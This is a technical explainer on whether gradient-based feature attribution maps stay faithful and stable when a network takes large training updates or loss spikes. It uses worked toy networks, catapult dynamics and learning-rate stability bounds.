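# Whether feature attribution maps remain reliable when a network is trained with occasional large gradient updates

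## Attribution maps, training updates and two meanings of reliability

A feature attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, that estimates how much each part contributed to one output of a neural network. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, or the columns of a table. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network gave a particular answer, and sometimes to catch one that gives right answers for bad reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

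An attribution map describes a network at one moment of its training, and training updates the network many thousands of times. Most updates are small, but occasionally one is much larger than those around it, often alongside a sharp, brief rise in training error. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows, and the map for one photograph puts its high scores on the animal. The error then spikes alongside a large update and soon falls back to its earlier level, but a new map for the same photograph puts its high scores on the grass.

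The network may now recognise cows by the pasture they usually stand in, in which case the new map is right and the network needs attention. Or the network may still rely on the animal, and the map moved for some reason that has little to do with what the network relies on. We can't tell which from the map alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) encountered the general form of this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method.

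### Training steps and two kinds of gradient

A network is a function f with a large number of adjustable values, its weights w. The loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data, and training lowers it in small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest method in common use, each step draws a random batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

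wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇w L(wₜ)

The number η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let anyone later compute maps for the network as it was at that point. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives an example from ordinary training, using a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes. After the first pass through the data, the map was unstructured noise, and by the fourth it was smooth, with opposite signs for the two classes. Some teams that train large models also use checkpoints to recover from a spike, by going back to an earlier one and skipping the batch that preceded the spike.

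The word "gradient" has two meanings in this subject. The parameter gradient, ∇w L in the formula above, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. It drives training but does not directly measure which pixels mattered. The input gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew this contrast in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they introduced the input gradient as a way to display what an image classifier responds to. A "large gradient update" uses parameter gradients, while a "gradient-based map" is made of input gradients, so the update can alter the map only by changing the weights.

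### Three ways to compute a map

The input gradient gives feature i the score

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The input gradient for a feature is the slope of the output as that feature changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues justified using it by analogy with a linear model, where the slope for each pixel is the pixel's weight. Near any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, and the input gradient gives that model's weights. Their saliency maps showed the size of the slope at each pixel but not its sign.

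Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate extends the local slope in a straight line to zero, so it goes wrong wherever the function bends, and networks bend a great deal. Their most common building block, the rectified linear unit ReLU(z), returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. When z is negative, the unit's slope is zero, even though its inactivity may carry information.

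Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with the bends by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to stand for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method then averages the input gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

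Its best-known property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in output.

A network with a single unit shows the differences. Let f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), and take the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Inside the brackets the sum is 2, so the unit is active and the output is 2. The input gradient is (2, 1), and because both features equal 1, gradient-times-input is (2, 1) as well. For IG, the line from the baseline passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the brackets is 3α − 1. The unit stays silent until α reaches one third and is active for the remaining two thirds of the way, so the average slopes are two thirds of (2, 1). That gives IG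 scores of (4/3, 2/3), which sum to 2, the output at the input minus the output of 0 at the baseline. The gradient-times-input scores sum to 3. (The parameter gradient is something else again. If the desired output were 1 and the loss (f − 1)², its entries for the two input weights would be 2 and 2.)

It would be natural to conclude that IG is the more accurate of the two here, but that depends on the check. One can set features to zero, see how far the output really falls, and compare the fall with the scores:

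| Features set to zero | Actual fall in output | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Gradient-times-input is exactly right for each feature alone but wrong for the two together, while IG is right only for the two together. Completeness constrains only the total, so scores of (2, 0) or (0, 2) would also satisfy it.

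### Faithfulness and stability

People who ask whether a map is reliable may mean one of two things. The first is faithfulness, the agreement between the map and the features the network actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In the cow example, if the network has come to rely on grass, high scores on grass are faithful even though they look wrong to a person, and a neat outline of the animal would be misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Because an explanation is a simplification, it will always depart from the network on some inputs, so a single counter-example is weak evidence about whether a method is good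 enough to use.

There is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one that generalises the table above. It is the squared difference between the actual change in the output when the input is disturbed and the change that the scores imply, averaged over many disturbances. The user has to choose the disturbances, and as the table shows, that choice can determine which map scores better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty, since working definitions of faithfulness in current use rank the same pair of explanations differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with completeness trivially pass any test of whether the scores sum correctly. IG will therefore pass such a test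 after any update, however strange its map has become.

The other meaning of reliability is stability, which means that maps stay similar under a change that is not supposed to matter. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, and the changes it considers include small noise in the input and moving from one checkpoint to the next. Its score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the maps before and after the change, so the score is 1 when the maps do not change.

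A map can be stable without being useful. Yeh and colleagues note that the explanation with the best possible stability is a "vacuous constant explanation", which gives the same scores for every input. Sengupta and colleagues tested stability between neighbouring moments of a time series, with no training update involved. A constant map scored a perfect 1.0, but a linear model built on the features it picked out explained none of the variation in the data. Gradient-times-input scored 0.21 for stability, and a linear model built on its features explained 87 per cent of the variation.

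Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. That is reasonable for the small, harmless changes they have in mind. For a large update it concedes too much, because a faithful map has to move when the network changes what it uses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the simplest case. In the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the input gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights mean a new map. (The same requirement lies behind their randomisation tests, which replace a network's weights or training labels with random ones and check that the map changes.)

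The single unit can illustrate the cow example. Let x₁ represent the animal and x₂ the grass, and suppose the two are equally strong in every training photograph, so that x₁ = x₂. If an update swaps the two weights, the network becomes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Both versions compute ReLU(3x₁ − 1) on the training data, so their outputs and loss are the same. However, the IG scores at (1, 1) change from (4/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 4/3), which ranks the grass above the animal.

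The new map is correct, because the new network gives a cow on sand, at (1, 0), an output of 0, whereas the old network gave it an output of 1. In the standard terms, used by Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, the animal is a core feature, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, and the grass is a spurious feature, which merely goes with the label in the training data. The loss often returns to its old level after a spike, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Catapults in SGD*, but this recovery cannot show which of the two features the network relies on.

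Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version of this conflict for rankings of features by importance. Suppose one model relies more on feature j than on feature k, and another relies more on k. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so placing either feature above the other makes it unfaithful to one of them. The only way to avoid this is to rank the features as tied. (They call a ranking that allows no ties "complete", which is unrelated to the completeness of IG.) They were considering separately trained models with correlated features, but the argument needs only two models that disagree. It therefore also applies to checkpoints before and after a large update, if they disagree in this way.

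An attribution map changes only if the network's function changes, but that change may be trivial. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical maps, and all three methods above meet this requirement because they depend only on the function and its slopes. Their one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises with x up to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 1.01, the output is 1 and the slope is 0. If an update moves the bend from 1 to 1.02, the output at that point rises only to 1.01, but the input gradient jumps from 0 to its full value of 1. IG, with a baseline of 0, goes only from 1 to 1.01. The second reading of the cow photograph is therefore possible, and how likely it is depends on the method.

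### One large update, a high learning rate, or a long run of training

"A large change in training" can refer to three different situations, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The narrowest is one large update, a single step that moves the weights much further than the steps around it. Under plain SGD this takes a large parameter gradient or a high learning rate. Many networks train with Adam instead, a method that rescales each weight's step by that weight's recent history. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, set out its rule:

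wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m̂ is a running average of the parameter gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient has been steady for a long time, the fraction is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by about η, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. If the gradient has been near zero and then jumps, the usual settings give a first step of about 3η, again almost regardless of the size of the jump. The effect on a map depends on how far the weights moved, which the size of the parameter gradient predicts poorly.

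A loss spike can indicate a large update but doesn't prove that one occurred. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) describes how one excessively large update to a single weight, at a high learning rate, can disturb the weights connected to it and set off a spike. Bai and colleagues instead attribute spikes to training that stays unstable over a run of steps, so the damage need not come from any one of them. The catapult, a spike that starts when the learning rate is too high for the local curvature of the loss, also unfolds over several steps. Determining whether an update was large requires measuring the distance between the weights before and after it.

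Using a high learning rate throughout training differs from making occasional large updates because every step is bigger and none stands out. Barsbey and colleagues train networks at low and high learning rates and use IG, among other tools, to compare how much each relies on core and spurious features. Such comparisons can show that the learning rate influences which features a network ends up using, but not how a single large update changes an attribution map, since the networks have taken different paths from the first step.

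Attributions can also shift over a long run of ordinary training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracks input attributions across successive checkpoints of the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think. They shifted most during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and less during the reinforcement learning that followed. Over such a stretch, the weights may move as far as they would in one very large update, but they do so in many small steps. The loss is measured again before each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

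These comparisons usually measure attribution drift, the change in the map for a fixed input between two checkpoints. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), which deals with ordinary fine-tuning, computes drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so it is 0 if the features keep their order and 2 if the order reverses. The swap of animal and grass would score 2, the maximum, even though the map was correct both times. If the checkpoints on either side of a spike are a thousand steps apart, the drift between them combines the effects of the jump, the recovery and several hundred steps of routine learning. Isolating the jump requires checkpoints saved immediately before and after it, and a second pair from a period without spikes for comparison.

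## How a change in the weights reaches the map

For a fixed input, an attribution map depends only on the network's weights. A small training step therefore changes the map by roughly the map's derivative with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change in the weights. For the input gradient of feature i, this first-order rule is

Δ(∂f/∂xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂wⱼ) × Δwⱼ

The second derivative in the sum measures how strongly weight j affects the slope of the output in feature i. The rule works for any optimiser because the only information it uses about the update is how far each weight moved. The change in gradient-times-input is the sum multiplied by xᵢ. For IG, the sum uses the average of the second derivative along the line from the baseline to the input, and the multiplier is xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

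The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on the map. A constant added to the network's final output doesn't affect any slope, so training can change it by any amount without changing the map. But a much smaller change to a weight in an early layer may alter the slope for every feature.

We can check the rule by hand on the single unit used earlier, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1). While the unit is active, its input gradient is its two input weights, as in the linear function that Adebayo and colleagues use, so the rule is exact. For the input (1, 1) and the loss (f − 1)², as before, the parameter gradient is 2 for each input weight and for the bias, the constant −1, which training also adjusts. With a learning rate of 0.1, all three parameters fall by 0.2. The unit becomes ReLU(1.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1.2), and its input gradient is (1.8, 0.8), as the rule predicts.

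With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights and the bias fall by 1, and the unit becomes ReLU(x₁ − 2). Under the rule, the input gradient should be (1, 0). But the input to the ReLU is now −1, so the unit outputs 0 and the true gradient is (0, 0).

### Why the rule fails for large steps

The rule is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate wherever the map depends nonlinearly on the weights. In deep networks this dependence is nonlinear even without ReLU units, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. Consider a chain of ten weights, all equal to 1, so that the output is w₁w₂…w₁₀x and the input gradient is the product of the weights. If every weight rises by 0.01, the rule gives a gradient of 1.10, close to the true value of 1.105. If every weight rises by 0.5, the rule gives 6, but the true value is about 58.

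ReLU units cause a different kind of failure, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The slope is constant on either side of that point, so its derivative is zero and a calculation based on derivatives can't detect that a switch is near. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) ran into this problem when searching for altered images that would produce a chosen map. The search needed the derivative of the map, which often vanishes in a ReLU network, so the paper replaced ReLU during the search with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) also uses softplus, with a small β, to keep a network's curvature low. Softplus spreads the jump over a distance of roughly 1/β, so the rule works for steps much shorter than that, but a large update can still carry a unit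 across the whole bend.

A second unit added to the first shows how much a switch can matter:

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(3x₂ − b)

The new unit depends only on x₂ and is active only when 3x₂ exceeds the threshold b, so at the input (1, 1) it switches on when b falls below 3. The table shows how the network changes as b falls, with IG computed from a baseline of (0, 0).

| Threshold b | Output | Gradient-times-input | IG |
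|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2 | (2, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| 3.01 | 2 | (2, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| 2.99 | 2.01 | (2, 4) | (1.33, 0.68) |
| 2.7 | 2.3 | (2, 4) | (1.33, 0.97) |
| 2.0 | 3 | (2, 4) | (1.33, 1.67) |

Suppose one update lowers b from 3.3 to 2.7. The output rises only from 2 to 2.3, but gradient-times-input changes from (2, 1) to (2, 4), so x₂ now ranks above x₁. IG changes from (1.33, 0.67) to (1.33, 0.97), and x₁ still ranks first. The first-order rule, applied at b = 3.3, predicts no change in either map.

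Whether gradient-times-input is wrong here depends on what the map is meant to measure. With b at 2.7, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1.3. By that check, x₁ still matters more, and the score of 4 for x₂ is much too high. But a small increase in x₂ now raises the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁, so the map is accurate about small changes. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should reflect abrupt changes in a model's behaviour, even if users expect something smoother. That is a fair defence of the jump if the question is how the network responds to small changes in the input, but a weak one if the question is how much x₂ contributed to the output of 2.3.

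When a step is too large for the first-order rule, it may still be possible to bound the change. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) let every weight vary within a fixed percentage of its value and calculate a range that must contain the resulting input gradient. They pass each weight's upper and lower limits forwards through the network to the output, then backwards to the input, which takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. In the two-unit network, if b varies within 10 per cent of 3 and the other weights stay fixed, the second unit's slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the input gradient for x₂ lies between 1 and 4. This range includes the jump that the first-order rule missed.

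Wicker and colleagues had in mind an adversary who tampers with the weights to corrupt explanations, but the guarantee covers any change within the limits, including a training step. However, the calculated range can be much wider than the true one, and for a large update to a deep network it may be too wide to be useful.

### When integration damps a switch

IG changed less in the two-unit network because it averages the input gradient over the whole line from the baseline, while gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the end of the line. At the point (α, α), the second unit is active only if 3α exceeds b. When b is 2.7, the unit is active on the last tenth of the line, so its slope of 3 adds only 0.3 to the score for x₂. As b falls below 3, the active part of the line grows from zero length, so the IG column of the table changes gradually.

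The damping depends on how much of the line the switch affects, and in some networks the switch affects the whole line. Completeness does not explain the damping, because it fixes only the total of the scores.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) studied ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The input gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and IG with a zero baseline equals gradient-times-input exactly. They saw this as an advantage because one gradient calculation could replace the 20 to 300 that IG usually takes. They also found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two areas they tested.

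For a large update, the same property removes the damping. Consider a two-unit network without biases:

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(3x₂ − cx₁)

At (1, 1), lowering c from 3.3 to 2.7 switches on the second unit and raises the output from 3 to 3.3. Both maps change from (2, 1) to (−0.7, 4). The scores still sum to the output, so completeness holds, but the score for x₁ changes sign. The second unit's switching boundary passes through the baseline, so the whole line from the baseline to the input changes sides at once.

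An update can also change IG without changing the input gradient. In the one-unit network, suppose an update changes the bias from −1 to +1, giving ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1). The unit is active at (1, 1) both before and after the update, so the input gradient and gradient-times-input both stay at (2, 1). But the unit was inactive for the first third of the line from the baseline, and now it is active along the whole line. This changes IG from (1.33, 0.67) to (2, 1).

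This change in IG reflects a real change in the network. Setting both features to zero used to lower the output by 2, from 2 to 0, and now lowers it by 3, from 4 to 1. Because both scores grew by half, a comparison based only on the order of the features, or on rescaled maps, would not detect the difference. The order can also change. In the last two rows of the table above, gradient-times-input is (2, 4) both times, but IG ranks x₁ first when b is 2.7 and x₂ first when b is 2. Neither method is more stable in general, because gradient-times-input responds to switches at the input itself, while IG responds to changes anywhere between the baseline and the input.

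Averaging over more noise can continue to make a map more stable after it has begun to make the map less faithful. Yeh and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an input, on a network that reads handwritten digits. As they increased the noise, the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, but their error in measuring how the output responds to disturbances first fell and then rose. The experiment changed the inputs to a network trained in the ordinary way, so it does not test the effect of an update.

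### How the two gradients are linked

Parameter gradients and input gradients are different quantities, but in a neural network they share a factor, because the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights. Write W₁ for that matrix, z = W₁x for the result, and δ for the derivative of the output with respect to z. (Biases do not affect the argument.) The chain rule then gives

∇x f = W₁ᵀδ

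∇W₁ f = δxᵀ

The first line is the input gradient. The second is the derivative of the output with respect to the first-layer weights, and its size is the size of δ times the size of x. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor, known as its spectral norm and written ‖W₁‖, so the input gradient can be no larger than ‖W₁‖ times the size of δ. Putting these together gives

‖∇x f‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖∇W₁ f‖ / ‖x‖

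If the output responds weakly to the first-layer weights, it must also respond weakly to the input, provided that those weights are not too large and the input is not too small. In the two-unit network with biases, the spectral norm of the first layer is about 3.26. Before the second unit switches on, the upper bound on the size of the input gradient is 3.26 and the actual size is 2.24. After it switches on, the bound is 4.61 and the actual size is 4.47.

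The inequality holds for any weights, including those during a loss spike. But it concerns the gradient of the output, whereas an update uses the gradient of the loss. For a squared loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by twice the error. A large update may therefore come from a large error on a few examples, even when the network's output responds weakly to its weights. An example that the network fits perfectly contributes nothing to the update, even if the output's gradient there is large. The inequality also limits only the size of the input gradient, not which features get high scores.

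### From the learning rate to smoother functions

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to argue that SGD favours networks whose output changes slowly with the input. They first ask which minima SGD can settle in. Suppose a single weight is at distance u from a minimum where the loss has curvature h. The gradient at the weight's current value is hu, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if ηh is less than 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle in a minimum with a curvature above 20, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the limit falls to 10.

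At a minimum where the network fits every training example exactly, the curvature of a squared loss comes entirely from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Ma and Ying prove that if such a minimum is stable under SGD, then for each weight the squared derivative of the output, averaged over the training examples, is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Combined with the first-layer inequality, this bound limits the average squared input gradient. A higher learning rate lowers the limit, so it should produce smoother functions.

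The simplest version of this limit is very loose because it adds up the contributions of all the weights. For a network with ten million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 200 million before the adjustment for the first layer and the size of the inputs. Higher-order versions depend less on the number of weights. The theorem makes it plausible that a higher learning rate reduces input gradients, but experiments are needed to show that the reduction is noticeable.

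Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on small pictures of clothing (the FashionMNIST dataset) and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, then the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. Across the trained networks, the sizes of the output's gradients with respect to the weights and with respect to the input were strongly correlated. Both gradients tended to be small when the learning rate was high or the batches were small.

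The inequality would become useless if the first-layer weights grew too large. In the clothing network, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then stayed almost level, which suggests that it does not keep growing. But the limit scales with the square of this norm, so it still became nearly five times looser during training.

Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, reached a similar prediction by another route. SGD moves in separate steps, and earlier work had shown that on average these steps behave like a smooth descent on a slightly different loss, which contains an extra penalty. For a squared loss over n training examples, they write the penalty as

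(η/4n) × Σ (f(x) − y)² × ‖∇w f(x)‖²

where y is the desired output. The penalty grows with the learning rate, and it discourages large gradients of the output with respect to the weights. An extension of the first-layer inequality to all the layers then carries this pressure over to the input gradients.

The penalty includes the squared error, so it is strongest early in training and fades as the network fits its data. Ma and Ying's argument applies at the end of training, when the error is zero. Dherin and colleagues also note that the penalty constrains the input gradients only while the spectral norms of the layers stay small, and these tend to grow during training. Both arguments describe the effect of a learning rate over many steps, and neither can be used to predict what a single large update will do to the input gradients, since one step can land far from any minimum and the penalty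 describes only average behaviour.

The following year, *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "geometric complexity" for the squared size of a network's input gradient, summed over the network's outputs and averaged over the training inputs. The outputs are the raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. For a linear function, geometric complexity is the sum of the squared weights.

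The 2021 experiment trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates. Networks trained at higher rates had smaller average squared input gradients at the point of best test accuracy. The 2022 experiments repeated this with plain SGD and no data augmentation, so that other techniques could not mask the effect. Every network reached zero training loss, and those trained with higher learning rates or smaller batches had lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Further runs with momentum and with Adam gave very similar results. One limitation listed in the 2022 paper is that the experiments used only small image datasets.

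Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, also found that higher learning rates lowered geometric complexity in another convolutional network, VGG-13. Two of the three had worked on the earlier papers, so this is not an independent replication. Munn et al. measured the complexity of the layer before the final classifier, whereas a map of a class score uses the gradient of the score itself.

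Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, provide a more independent test. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with five random starts for each. Once the training loss was close to zero, the networks trained at higher rates had reached flatter minima and their outputs were less sensitive to the input, which agrees with Ma and Ying.

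However, Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in the explanation. They trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of dataset and architecture, and compared each network's sensitivity with the limit from the first-layer argument. In some combinations the correlation was negative, so networks with a higher limit tended to be less sensitive. Sensitivity still rose with the curvature of the loss, which suggests that the problem lies in the factor containing the first-layer weights. When the limit included every layer, the correlation was positive in every combination. The link between flat minima and small input gradients therefore seems real, but the first-layer inequality alone does not explain it.

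They also compared 181 vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with different architectures, training data and training procedures. Flatter minima generally went with lower sensitivity, but only after both measures were adjusted for scale, and a few families of models did not fit the trend. The theory also requires a squared loss close to zero. That condition fails during a loss spike, so we cannot use even the improved version to infer how smooth the network is at that moment.

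### Smaller gradients and faithful maps

The size of a network's input gradients doesn't determine how faithful its map is. If we halve the network's output, every input gradient also halves, but the map is exactly as faithful as before. We therefore can't conclude that networks trained at high learning rates have more reliable maps just because their input gradients are smaller.

The cow example shows that smaller gradients need not reflect better features either. Suppose again that the animal x₁ and the grass x₂ are equally strong in every training photograph. These three networks then give the same outputs on the training data:

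| Network | Input gradient when active | Squared size |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x₁ − 1) | (3, 0) | 9 |
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| ReLU(1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 |

The first network, which ignores the grass, has the largest input gradient, and the network that relies equally on the animal and the grass has the smallest. In this case, pressure towards small input gradients would make a network rely more on the grass, which is the spurious feature. Real features differ in strength and in how easily a network learns them, so the pressure could also have the opposite effect. In all three networks, the input gradient correctly gives the slope for each feature.

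There is some evidence that smoother networks can have more faithful maps. It comes mainly from adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on inputs deliberately altered to fool it. Yeh and colleagues found that every explanation method they tried was less sensitive and, by their measure, more faithful on an adversarially trained digit classifier than on an ordinary one. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also reports more faithful input gradients after adversarial training, and it treats faithfulness and stability as separate questions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, concludes that adversarial retraining can ease the tension between faithfulness and stability.

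These results show that stability and faithfulness can improve together, but not that a high learning rate improves either. Adversarial training directly penalises a network for responding to small, misleading changes in the input, whereas a high learning rate makes input gradients smaller only as a side effect, and may do so without changing which features the network relies on.

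## Where large updates come from and what they do to average input gradients

The stability condition from the previous section, that the learning rate multiplied by the curvature must stay below 2, also explains where many large updates come from. A loss with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions, and the steepest direction sets the limit. This gives the critical learning rate:

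η_crit = 2 / (largest curvature of the loss)

If the learning rate exceeds this value, the weights overshoot the bottom of the valley in the steepest direction and land higher on the other side. The slope is steeper there, so the next step is longer and overshoots further. Large updates of this kind therefore develop from an instability that begins with small updates.

The loss doesn't have to rise as soon as the learning rate becomes critical, because it may still be falling along other directions. Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer network with Adam and found that the largest curvature, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, exceeded the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. Each spike began when the curvature along the gradient also passed the limit. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reports a similar gap in a small transformer.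 Several curvatures stayed 5 to 14 per cent above the limit while the curvature along the actual step was equal to it, and training did not diverge.

### A catapult with two weights

The smallest network that shows a catapult has one input and two weights in a chain, f(x) = w₁w₂x. Suppose it has one training example, x = 1 with a desired output of 1, and the loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. At each minimum, the largest curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 if both weights are 1 and grows as they become more unequal. With a learning rate of 0.95, training can settle only where w₁² + w₂² is below about 2.1.

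Each step subtracts 0.95(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ from w₁ and 0.95(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ from w₂. Suppose training starts at (1.6, 0.6), where the loss is already tiny. The largest curvature there is about 2.9, so the critical learning rate is about 0.69 and the actual rate of 0.95 is too high.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Size of the update | Input gradient w₁w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.60 | – | 0.96 | 0.0008 |
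| 1 | 1.62 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.196 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.480 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.0019 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.0017 |

For the first five steps, the product swings around 1 by a growing amount, and the updates grow with it. The sixth update is about 17 times as long as the first. It takes w₂ almost to zero, and the seventh brings the weights near a much flatter minimum. The swings then shrink by about a tenth per step, and training settles close to (1.04, 0.96). The curvature there is 2.0 and the critical rate is just under 1, so training is now stable at a learning rate of 0.95.

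The input gradient of this network is w₁w₂. Gradient-times-input and IG with a baseline of zero both equal w₁w₂x, so at x = 1 the same column gives all three maps. A map computed at step 6 would show that the input hardly matters, which is true of the network at that step but not of the task or of the network a few steps later. At every minimum the map is exactly 1. The weights finish 0.67 from where they started, about ten times the length of the first update, but the map starts at 0.96 and ends at 1.

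With a learning rate of 0.5, training from the same starting point goes directly to a minimum near (1.61, 0.62) without a spike. The map is again 1, so a catapult has no lasting effect on the map in this network.

### A catapult that changes the map

The map returns to 1 because there is only one feature, so fitting the example fixes the whole function. Let x₁ again represent the animal and x₂ the grass, with both equal to 1 in the training photograph, and let the grass reach the output through a single weight v:

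f = w₁w₂x₁ + vx₂

Any weights with w₁w₂ + v = 1 now fit the photograph, and the largest curvature at such a minimum is w₁² + w₂² + 1. Training starts at w₁ = w₂ = 0.96 and v = 0.10, where the loss is 0.0002. The map there is (0.92, 0.10), so the network relies mainly on the animal. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises to 0.52 by the ninth step and then falls sharply. The weights settle near w₁ = w₂ = 0.54 and v = 0.70, which gives a map of (0.30, 0.70).

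The output for the training photograph is again 1, but the network now relies mainly on the grass, and all three maps correctly show this. Some shift of this sort was unavoidable because, at this learning rate, no minimum with an animal score above about 0.55 is stable. The animal's path through two weights makes the loss too steep there. If the grass had taken the two-weight path, the same catapult would have moved the network towards the animal, so a large update could remove a spurious feature as easily as strengthen one.

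### Where spikes appear in real networks

Zhu and colleagues used the tangent kernel to look for catapults in larger networks. The kernel is a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry is the dot product of the output's parameter gradients for two examples, and it measures how much an update made for one example changes the output for the other. For the two-weight chain, the table has a single entry, w₁² + w₂².

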